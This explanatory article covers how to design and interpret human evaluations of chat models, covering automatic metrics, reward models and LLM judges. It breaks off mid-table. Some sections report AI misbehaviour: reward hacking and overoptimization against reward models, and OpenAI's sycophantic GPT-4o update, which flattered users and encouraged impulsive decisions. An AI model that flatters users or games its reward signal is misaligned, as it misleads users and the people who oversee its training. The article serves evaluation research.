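# Human evaluation of chat model outputs: how to design it, read it and combine it with automatic measures

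## What a human evaluation of a chat model is

A chat model is a program that takes a message from a user and generates a reply. Most requests, such as writing an email, explaining a rash or planning a trip, have no answer key to check the reply against. In a human evaluation, people read the model's responses and judge them by following written instructions. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that language researchers still treat human evaluation as the gold standard for long free-form text, though many papers leave out how they did it.

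*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from Tufts University and the US Army's Soldier Center, makes a good case for treating human evaluation as measurement rather than as asking people what they like. On that view, the people, the instructions and the scale together form an instrument, which can be badly built.

### The parts of an annotation pass

An annotation pass is one round in which raters judge a fixed set of responses under fixed instructions. It has these parts:

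- the prompts: what users send the model, including any earlier turns of the conversation
- the responses: what each model answers to those prompts
- the guideline: the written instructions that tell raters what to judge and how
- the raters: the people who judge, who may be experts, ordinary users or paid workers
- the scale: the form a judgment takes, such as a score from 1 to 7 for one response (an absolute rating) or a choice of the better of two (a pairwise comparison)
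- the analysis: the rules for turning a pile of judgments into a result

In an invented example, a company runs a general-purpose assistant on model A. Its engineers have built model B, and a team must decide whether B should replace A. The team collects 200 prompts, generates one response from each model to each prompt, and asks three raters to each compare every pair, which gives 600 judgments.

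One of the prompts comes from a tenant who wants a short, polite email asking the landlord to return a deposit withheld over a scratched floor. The team sends the prompt to both models and stores their responses. The rating page shows the prompt above the two responses, which are labeled "Response 1" and "Response 2" and appear in random order without the models' names. The rater reads the prompt, works out what the tenant wanted, then reads both responses with the guideline at hand. Response 1 is four paragraphs long and threatens a lawsuit, while Response 2 is five polite sentences. The rater picks Response 2, types a one-line reason and saves. The software stores a row with the item number, the rater's number, the position of each model, the choice, the reason and the time taken. The team matches "Response 2" to model B only during the analysis.

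Suppose the 600 rows contain 330 choices for B, 210 for A and 60 ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, B's win rate is (330 + 30) / 600, or 60%. If the team drops the ties, the win rate is 330 / 540, or about 61%. The gap is small here, but it grows with the number of ties, so the team should state its tie rule alongside the win rate.

The raters in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) were told to read the prompt first, consider each response on its own merits, use the full scale and apply the same standards throughout. Each item typically took them two to five minutes, so the 600 judgments would take 20 to 50 hours.

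An older evaluation shows how much work is involved besides reading the responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Raters scored each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made things up or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters skipped prompts where the task was very unclear.

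The guideline deserves more effort than it usually gets, because raters learn what the team means by quality only from it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice given by language models, provides a test of how well a guideline can teach this. Two lay raters from the recruitment site Prolific received a description of what each score means, worked examples and a comprehension check, then scored 191 items on three criteria. Their average scores closely matched those of the study's authors, with agreement coefficients of 0.82 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

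### Automatic metrics

A team that trains a new version every week can't spend twenty to fifty hours on a human comparison for each one, so most day-to-day evaluation is automatic.

An automatic metric is a score that a program computes by a fixed rule. Some metrics check the output directly. For a coding prompt, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests and reports the share passed. Other measures rarely improve on a good test, but no such test exists for the tenant's email.

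Word-overlap metrics are meant to fill that gap by measuring how many words a response shares with one or more reference answers. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share of the response's word sequences that also occur in the reference, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the response is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, puts more weight on how much of the reference appears in the response. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between.

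BLEU can score a potentially harmful answer above a sound one. Suppose the reference answer is "Take the tablets with food twice a day" and a model answers "Take the tablets with food twice a week". The model's answer matches the reference on 7 of its 8 single words, 6 of its 7 two-word sequences, 5 of its 6 three-word sequences and 4 of its 5 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.5, and the BLEU score is its fourth root, 0.84, which is very high for an answer that could harm someone. Another model's answer, "Swallow one at breakfast and one at dinner", is sound advice but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

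Translation suffers less from this because the source sentence limits what a correct output can look like, while a conversation leaves far more room. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0. When they compared metrics with human ratings, the four-word version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.34 on Twitter conversations and 0.12 on technical support chats, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Ratings from two halves of the human judges correlated with each other at about 0.95.

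For years, that result was the standard reason to ignore word overlap in chat, but it now needs a qualification. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took about 900 pairs of responses on which real users had voted, had strong language models write five reference answers per prompt, and picked the response in each pair with the higher BLEU score. Their picks matched the users' votes 74.2% of the time. A large reward model (explained below) matched them 75.6% or 77.6% of the time; the paper gives both figures.

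I don't think this makes BLEU suitable for the team's purposes, and the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues had a single reference and correlated scores across responses to different conversations, while Chang and colleagues had five good references and only had to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Word overlap works when someone can supply references that resemble the good answers. With one reference from a weak model, BLEU's agreement with the votes fell to 60.9%, below the 65.1% achieved by always picking the longer response. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where the same answer can be written in many ways.

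### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model takes a prompt and one response, with no reference answer, and outputs a number that is higher for responses people would be more likely to choose. Developers usually build one to train a chat model on its scores.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) credits to Bradley and Terry (1952) and calls the default for this kind of training. It gives each competitor a score s and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

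P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(s_B - s_A)))

If model B has a score of 1.2 and model A a score of 0.8, the difference is 0.4, exp(-0.4) is about 0.67, and the probability is 1 / 1.67, or 60%, which is the win rate the team found. Equal scores give 50%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook), so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

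To fit a reward model, developers apply the formula to single responses instead of whole chat models. They start from a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a number. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. Suppose the rater chose the courteous email, but the partly trained reward model scores it 0.8 and the threatening one 1.2. By the formula, the rater's choice had a probability of only 40%. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.91. If the two scores were swapped, it would be 0.51. After each pair, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with a larger adjustment when the prediction was further off.

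InstructGPT's developers got many pairs from each ranking by asking raters to rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are closely related, and when the developers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together, the reward model overfitted: it fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

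The formula rests on assumptions that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says are often violated. One number must capture everything people care about in a response, preferences must not run in circles (A over B, B over C and C over A), and it must not matter which rater judged the pair. If B writes better code and A writes better letters, a single score per model hides that difference, which may matter a great deal to the team. A reward model learns only what its raters rewarded, and a chat model trained hard against it can score higher while its responses get worse.

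### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate or compare responses in place of a person. It receives instructions, the user's prompt, one or two responses and sometimes a reference answer, and it usually writes an explanation followed by a score or a choice. In one prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the judge receives a reference answer and the whole conversation. It has to compare the response with the reference, identify mistakes, explain its assessment, and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract.

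The team could give an LLM judge much the same guideline it wrote for its raters and get 600 judgments quickly. According to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, such judges do well where the criteria are explicit and people largely agree, but are much less reliable on questions that are subjective or need expertise. A judge that works for one task may fail on another, so someone has to check it on the task at hand.

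### Why agreement is not enough

Reliability is how consistent a procedure's judgments are when someone repeats it or uses different raters. Validity is whether the procedure measures the quality it is meant to measure. People often confuse the two, partly because reliability is much easier to quantify.

Suppose one of the team's prompts is a question about the deadline for a tax return. Model A gives the right date in one plain sentence. Model B gives the wrong date, with a tidy checklist of documents to gather. Three raters, instructed to choose the more accurate response, all choose B without looking up the date. Three other raters do the same a week later. Reliability is perfect even though all six judgments are wrong. Adding a hundred more raters who don't look up the date would only make the team more confident in the mistake. An instruction to check dates against the tax office's website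 might fix it.

If the guideline had been to choose the response with the better layout, the same choices could have been valid, because validity depends on what the team wants to conclude. The Tufts and Army review makes the same point about user satisfaction, which can be a valid measure of perceived helpfulness without being a valid measure of factual accuracy.

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed about 77% of the time. These figures measure reliability, but the researchers also raised a validity problem: the raters hadn't written the prompts, so they may have misjudged what the user wanted. If two raters misread a prompt in the same way, the agreement figure won't reveal it. Low reliability is still a problem, because when raters often disagree about a plain fact such as a date, their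 judgments can't be very accurate.

### What the judgments are for

The most familiar use of human judgments is to compare two models, but they also supply the preferences that train a reward model. These two uses can need different guidelines, even within one project. When the InstructGPT researchers collected training data, they prioritized helpfulness to the user. In the final evaluation, they asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, because those were what they cared about most.

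They also split the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. The team should do the same. If it trains a model C on its 600 judgments, it will need new prompts to evaluate C.

The remaining use, which Mei and colleagues describe as increasingly common, is to check LLM judges. The team can run a judge on the same 200 pairs and count how often it agrees with the raters. On the tax question, a judge that picks B would count as correct.

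## What human raters find that reward models and automatic metrics miss

A reward model can predict raters' choices almost as well as raters predict each other's and still be a poor target for training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, so there wasn't much room for a higher score.

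That average doesn't show which pairs the reward model gets wrong. Raters often disagree about an email for their own reasons, and with enough raters those differences partly cancel out. But a reward model that overvalues some feature, such as length, overvalues it in every response. A chat model trained on those scores will write responses with more of that feature.

### How training exploits a reward model's errors

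The pairs in a reward model's training data mostly come from earlier versions of the chat model. Suppose the longer response in those pairs was usually the more thorough one. The reward model then learns to score longer responses higher, which works well enough while responses run from 100 to 400 words. But training pushes the chat model toward higher scores, and soon it writes 900-word responses, longer than any the raters judged. The reward model still scores these highly because nothing in its data corrects it, while a person reading one would quickly see that it is too long.

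In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimization against a reward model goes wrong as it continues. Paying people to judge responses at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized against a smaller model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the truth.

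One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling. The chat model writes n responses to a prompt, and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. A larger n means harder optimization. The researchers quantified this with the KL divergence, which measures how far the kept responses have moved from what the chat model would normally write. For best-of-n, it is log n - (n - 1)/n, using the natural logarithm, which is 0 when n is 1 and about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Their distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 responses.

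If the unoptimized model's average true score is set to 0, the true score after best-of-n sampling follows a simple curve:

R(d) = d(alpha - beta d)

Alpha is how fast quality rises at the start, and beta is how fast the gain declines. With alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1, the true score is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. It falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the responses are no better than they were before optimization. Beyond that point they are worse.

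Those values of alpha and beta are only an illustration. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held up when they tested it up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chat model itself to earn higher scores. The curve for that method was R(d) = d(alpha - beta log d), with different constants.

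With both methods, the small reward model's score kept rising roughly in line with d, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. More selection would still improve quality, though only half as fast as the reward model's score rises, so Gao and colleagues concluded that such error can't explain why the true score falls. They attributed the fall mostly to responses that no longer resemble the training pairs, like the 900-word ones above. In other experiments with InstructGPT, they had seen optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

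They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If that held for the team choosing between models A and B, its 600 judgments would be enough to compare the two but too few to train a reward model from scratch.

The study's biggest weakness is that its "true" score came from a larger reward model, not from people judging whether the responses had got worse. The researchers acknowledged that this also leaves out the gap between what raters mark as better and what people actually want. Later work has also used models in place of human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train a chat model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but it used GPT-4's choices as the truth. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting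 scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters for the same purpose.

Aouad and colleagues also consider the amount of data. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. Optimizing beyond what the comparisons support risks making the responses worse.

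*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that people rarely supply the true score because collecting dense human feedback throughout training is infeasible. Two of its authors checked their automatic reference by hand at 24 points in training, and their scores differed from it by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. They used the same scoring guidelines as the automatic judge, so the check can't reveal faults in those guidelines.

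### Reward models tested against people

Other researchers have compared reward models with people directly, without training a chat model against them. The results vary a lot with the reward model and the task. *DualEval* (2026) tested one public and one proprietary reward model on pairs of responses where people had picked a clear winner, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On 376 general prompts, the public model picked the same winner 59.6% of the time and the proprietary one 74.2%. On mathematics, the figures were 70.8% and 87.5%. The public model did worst on coding, at 57.3%.

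Creative writing is even harder for reward models. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), trained expert raters scored stories, poems, advertising copy and other pieces. The study kept 1,800 pairs in which the raters preferred one piece and neither had obvious errors. Four reward models of the usual kind, which output only a number, picked the preferred piece 52.7% of the time on average. The researchers conclude that such models mainly learn to detect errors. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the four models was built for mathematics and its results on the English pairs are almost identical to another model's, which suggests a copying mistake. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% on the English pairs, though two others of that type scored 56.8% and 62.5%.

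*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test for explaining the errors. The researchers had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with those of four reward models.

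The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed over 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. For lists and numbered points, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people liked them too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked at the human choices used to train these reward models. When only one of two responses contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Across the features in the study, the reward models' choices correlated with the exaggerated feature at +0.36 on average, while people's choices on the same pairs correlated at -0.12. The models seem to have turned weak patterns in the labels into strong preferences.

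The rewrites were deliberately extreme, so 39.4% overstates how often a reward model would disagree with people on ordinary responses. But a chat model trained heavily on a reward model's scores moves toward extreme responses, where the errors matter most.

Reward models also do poorly at judging preferences that differ from person to person. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge responses tailored to a particular user had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 means identical order. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, and the researchers argue that ideally the user should judge the responses tailored to them.

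*WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on feedback that users gave during real conversations. The model matched or beat conventional reward models on standard tests without any paid comparisons. Such feedback is cheap and plentiful, and it comes from the people the product is for. Training on it can also go wrong, as OpenAI learned in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through review.

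OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the clicks had probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses.

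OpenAI runs offline tests on fixed sets of prompts before release, and the new model's results generally looked good. The tests cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, but none of those used to decide on a launch specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while the rest kept the old one. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

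OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, an exercise it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. They didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

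The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems, including those with personality and hallucination, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its review, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an early testing phase for users who opt in.

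The evidence that tipped the decision also came from people, through thumbs-up ratings and choices in A/B tests, so this case doesn't simply show people catching what machines miss. Both measures were misleading because they recorded whether users liked a response when they read it, and people tend to like being agreed with. An earlier OpenAI statement, copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who is told that quitting a job without savings is brave may well click thumbs-up, and that click stays in the data even if they later struggle to pay rent.

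The testers, by contrast, spent a long time with the model and compared its behavior with OpenAI's written guidelines for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy. They had no personal stake in hearing that their plans were good.

It's harder to say how much weight such impressions deserve, because OpenAI gave no figures for the A/B test and didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If testers feel uneasy about every release, blocking a launch each time would be a bad rule. But OpenAI could have looked into what the unease was about before deciding whether to launch. For example, if two colleagues say that model B "feels too eager", the team can spend an afternoon writing 50 prompts in which a user proposes something unwise, reading B's answers and counting how many are too eager.

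### The goblins

Some faults are visible only across many responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer can be charming, so a rater comparing two responses would have little reason to mark it down, and an average quality score would barely move.

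After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

Mentions of goblins and other creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without creature words for the same tasks. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favor the outputs with creature words in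 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to responses with it. OpenAI explains that habits learned through reinforcement learning don't stay within the setting where they were rewarded, and that some of the model's own outputs later became training examples. In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these words in Codex, its coding tool.

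A word count, one of the simplest automatic metrics, would have caught the "goblin" tic on the first day, but someone had to read enough responses to know which word to count. People also had to interpret the counts. The search turned up "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as further tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Reading without a scale

The team can look for such faults by reading a sample of responses before deciding what to score. It takes 100 of its prompts and puts each model's responses in a separate pile, labeled only X or Y. Reading one model's responses in a row makes repeated habits easier to notice. Two people read both piles without a scale or a list of criteria. Whenever something bothers them, they mark the passage and describe the problem in a few plain words.

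Their notes will be messy at first. One reader might write "sucks up to user" where the other writes "why is it praising the question?" They go through the notes together, group those that describe the same fault, and give each group a name specific enough for a third person to apply, such as "opens by praising the question" rather than "bad tone." Then they reread both piles and count how often each fault occurs, since they may have missed a fault in response 5 that they first named at response 80.

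Suppose the counts per 100 responses come out like this, again with invented numbers:

| Fault | Model A | Model B | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a mistaken assumption in the prompt | 4 | 13 | Adds a yes/no question for raters |
| Opens by praising the question | 2 | 31 | Counts it with a script and asks raters whether it bothers them |
| Ignores a length limit in the prompt | 12 | 9 | Writes a script that counts words |
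| States a fact the readers couldn't confirm | 8 | 10 | Gives the response to someone with time to look it up |

The frequent faults become criteria or scripts for the annotation pass. A rare fault may also deserve a criterion if it is serious, because a single response that gives a dangerous dose of a medicine matters more than 31 compliments. The team chose these categories after seeing this sample, so it should count again on new prompts before claiming that B is worse than A on any of them. The team can still miss faults after reading 100 responses. A fault that occurs in 2% of responses has a 13% chance of not appearing in a sample that size, and a reader who sees it only once may dismiss it.

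Raters strongly preferred InstructGPT, but its researchers noticed several faults while using it informally. It went along with false assumptions, offering several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It also hedged too much, saying there was no way to predict accurately what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. And it struggled when a prompt contained several constraints at once.

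The researchers suspected that they had caused the hedging by instructing raters to reward humility, a preference the reward model then picked up. If so, more ratings under the same guideline wouldn't have exposed the fault, because raters following it would have counted the hedging as a virtue. Someone had to read the responses without applying the guideline to notice the problem.

### What automatic checks catch

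Human raters also miss many errors, some of which a short program can catch. Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the number of days in a given February, and the model's code treats every fourth year as a leap year. The code is tidy and gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. Most raters would probably approve it, and some programmers would too. But it would fail a test with the year 2100, which isn't a leap year.

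A response with six references looks well researched, and a rater who has five minutes for the item is unlikely to look them all up. A program can check whether each cited article exists and contains the quoted words. Judging whether the article supports the claim is harder, and the team still needs a person to read the article to do that.

Reward models also miss violations of exact instructions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they detect when a response breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". Each item had four responses, only one of which obeyed the rule. The best of the leading models listed in the paper picked that response 66.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers used small programs to decide which responses obeyed, then checked every item by hand to make sure that obeying the rule hadn't spoiled the response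 in some other way, which a program couldn't have detected.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows that training can make people prefer a model's outputs while lowering its scores on some benchmarks. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the first version of the training made the model worse than GPT-3 at several tasks with known answers, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), picking the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French into English.

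The researchers repaired much of the damage by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the later training. The model then surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still lagged on DROP, translation and a version of SQuAD. Raters' preferences hardly changed after the repair, and they had not reflected the original damage either, so without the benchmarks the researchers might have missed both.

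The raters weren't necessarily careless, because they rarely saw the tasks on which the model had got worse. Their prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions, while about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

The researchers also trained one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, both large collections of public benchmark tasks with instructions added. On customers' prompts, raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. A team that relied on such benchmarks could have picked a model its customers liked much less.

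To choose between A and B, the team should therefore run a fixed set of coding and factual tests alongside the human comparison and report the results separately. If B wins 60% of the comparisons but passes fewer of the code tests, averaging the two into one score would hide the drop in coding performance from the people deciding whether it is acceptable.

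## Deciding what raters judge and on what scale

Before the team writes questions for raters, it should write down which results would lead it to replace model A with model B. Suppose it would switch if B's responses leave users with less to do, B carries out requests at least as often as A, and B doesn't go along with more of its users' mistakes. The team added the last condition after reading sample responses in which B accepted mistaken assumptions more often than A. A criterion belongs in the annotation pass only if some result on it could change the decision. The team shouldn't ask raters how varied each response's vocabulary is, for example, because the answer wouldn't affect its choice between A and B.

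"Which response is more helpful?" mixes the three conditions together. Suppose a tenant wants an email reminding the landlord that the deposit is due back within 14 days, when the legal limit is actually 30. Response 1 is a polished email that cites the 14 days. Response 2 explains the real limit but contains no email. One rater picks Response 1 because the tenant asked for an email, and another picks Response 2 because it saves the tenant from making a false claim. Both have followed the instruction, and the team learns only that they disagree. Three narrower questions would show where each response falls short:

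- Does the response do everything the prompt asks? (yes or no, for each response)
- Does the response repeat or rely on a factual mistake? (yes or no, for each response)
- Which response would leave the user with less to do? (a choice between the two)

Raters who don't know the facts can't tell just by reading a response whether it contains mistakes. Someone with more time can look up the checkable claims in the prompt and both responses, then write a short fact note that raters see next to the prompt and responses.

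### What a definition can settle

More precise definitions improve some criteria and make others worse. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort rating tasks by how much the answer depends on the rater. The number of words in a response has one right answer, so if two raters disagree, one has made an error. A guideline can define well what counts as a response relying on a mistake, though some cases will remain unclear. Whether praise for the question is annoying depends on the rater's taste and experience, and reasonable people will differ.

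For questions of taste, Kraus and Kroll advise against trying to define the concept exhaustively. They retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by how violent they were and worked hard to get raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted that, so the researchers had made their ratings more reliable but less valid.

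A small trial can show whether a criterion needs a clearer rule or depends on the rater's taste. A few raters judge the same ten pairs, and the team then checks whether a clearer instruction would have prevented each disagreement. If one rater counted a missing subject line as unfinished work and another didn't, the team adds a rule. If they disagree about whether "Great question!" is irritating, the team keeps both judgments and reports the split.

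### The formats

With absolute ratings from 1 to 7, the team can report each model's average or the share of its responses that scored below 3. If the team adds a model C later, it only has to score C's responses, provided the raters and the guideline stay the same. But raters use scales differently. A strict rater might give an ordinary email a 4 and a lenient one a 6, so if the strict rater gets more of B's responses, B will look worse than it is. Giving every rater both models' responses to the same prompts fixes that imbalance. Describing what each point on the scale means also helps, but raters may still give many responses a 6 even though some are clearly better than others.

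A pairwise comparison avoids much of this, because a rater who hesitates between 5 and 6 can often tell which of two emails is better. With two models, the rater reads both responses and makes one comparison per prompt. The number of pairs grows quickly with more models, from 6 per prompt with four models to 28 with eight. The main weakness of the resulting win rate is that it doesn't show whether either response is acceptable, so one model can win even if both give the tenant the wrong deadline.

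The team also has to decide whether to allow ties. Suppose raters consider 40 of 100 pairs equal and prefer B in 40 of the other 60. If they must choose and their guesses on the equal pairs split evenly, B wins 60 times, the same result as counting each tie as half a win. But the team can't see that raters considered 40 pairs equal. Allowing ties preserves that information, although some raters will use them to avoid hard decisions. Separate buttons for "equal, both usable" and "equal, neither usable" also partly fix the win rate's main weakness, which is that it doesn't show whether either response is usable.

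Best-worst choice works well for comparing more than two models. The rater reads, say, four responses and picks the best and the worst. Those two choices decide five of the six pairwise comparisons, because the best beats the other three and the two in the middle beat the worst. Analysts usually give a response +1 each time a rater picks it as best and -1 each time a rater picks it as worst. The rater has to keep four texts in mind, and the scores are only relative, so even the best of four bad responses gets +1.

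A yes/no question produces a rate, such as "13% of B's responses accepted a mistaken assumption", which managers can understand without training in statistics. Raters can answer it quickly once they have read the response. But a misspelled street name and a dangerous dose of medicine each count as one error, unless the team writes a separate question for serious errors.

Marking faulty passages gives engineers the most detail. The rater highlights the wrong words and labels the type of error, and sometimes its severity. This is slow, and raters need training, because one may highlight a single wrong date while another highlights the whole sentence. Longer responses also collect more marks because they contain more text. Raters need a separate box for important omissions, since there are no words to highlight.

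### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric is a list of specific things a response should or shouldn't contain, each worth a number of points. A team can use the same rubric for all prompts, but the items can be far more specific if it writes a separate rubric for each prompt.

For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how well models handle health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, about ten per conversation. A criterion might be that the response tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion is worth between -10 and 10 points, with negative values for things a response shouldn't do. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the highest total it could have earned.

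The original tenant's email was about a deposit the landlord had withheld over a scratched floor. A rubric for it might give 5 points for asking for the deposit back, 3 for mentioning the floor, 4 for staying polite and -6 for threatening legal action, so the highest possible total is 12. A polite email that asks for the deposit and mentions the floor, without threatening legal action, scores 12/12, or 100%. One that does both but is impolite and threatens legal action scores (5 + 3 - 6) / 12, or about 17%.

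Rubrics let experts apply their knowledge once, when they write the criteria, so later raters only have to check whether a response meets them. In HealthBench, a language model does that checking, so the physicians' judgment is in the criteria and not in the individual scores. Writing the criteria takes time. Ten for each of the team's 200 prompts would be 2,000 criteria.

A rubric can also miss faults its author didn't foresee, such as a goblin metaphor in a condolence letter. Adding up the points lets strengths offset serious faults. If a response earns all 20 available points but loses 8 for recommending a dangerous dose, it still scores 60%. The team should separately report how many responses have faults that serious.

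### A comparison of six methods

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer, a German research organization, tried several of these formats on the same texts. They randomly assigned 20 people to four scoring methods, five to each. They also collected spoken and written comments from everyone, which they count as two further methods.

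The texts answered one question, "Why are listening tests conducted?", using a short passage from the institute's intranet. They came from GPT-4, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Luminous Base, all now old models. The researchers generated 20 answers per model and kept one of the best and one of the worst from each, for eight texts in total. Participants judged them on ten criteria, including correctness, completeness and readability.

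GPT-4 came first under all four scoring methods, but the order of the other models changed:

| Method | Average time per person | Second, third and fourth place | Estimated number of raters needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
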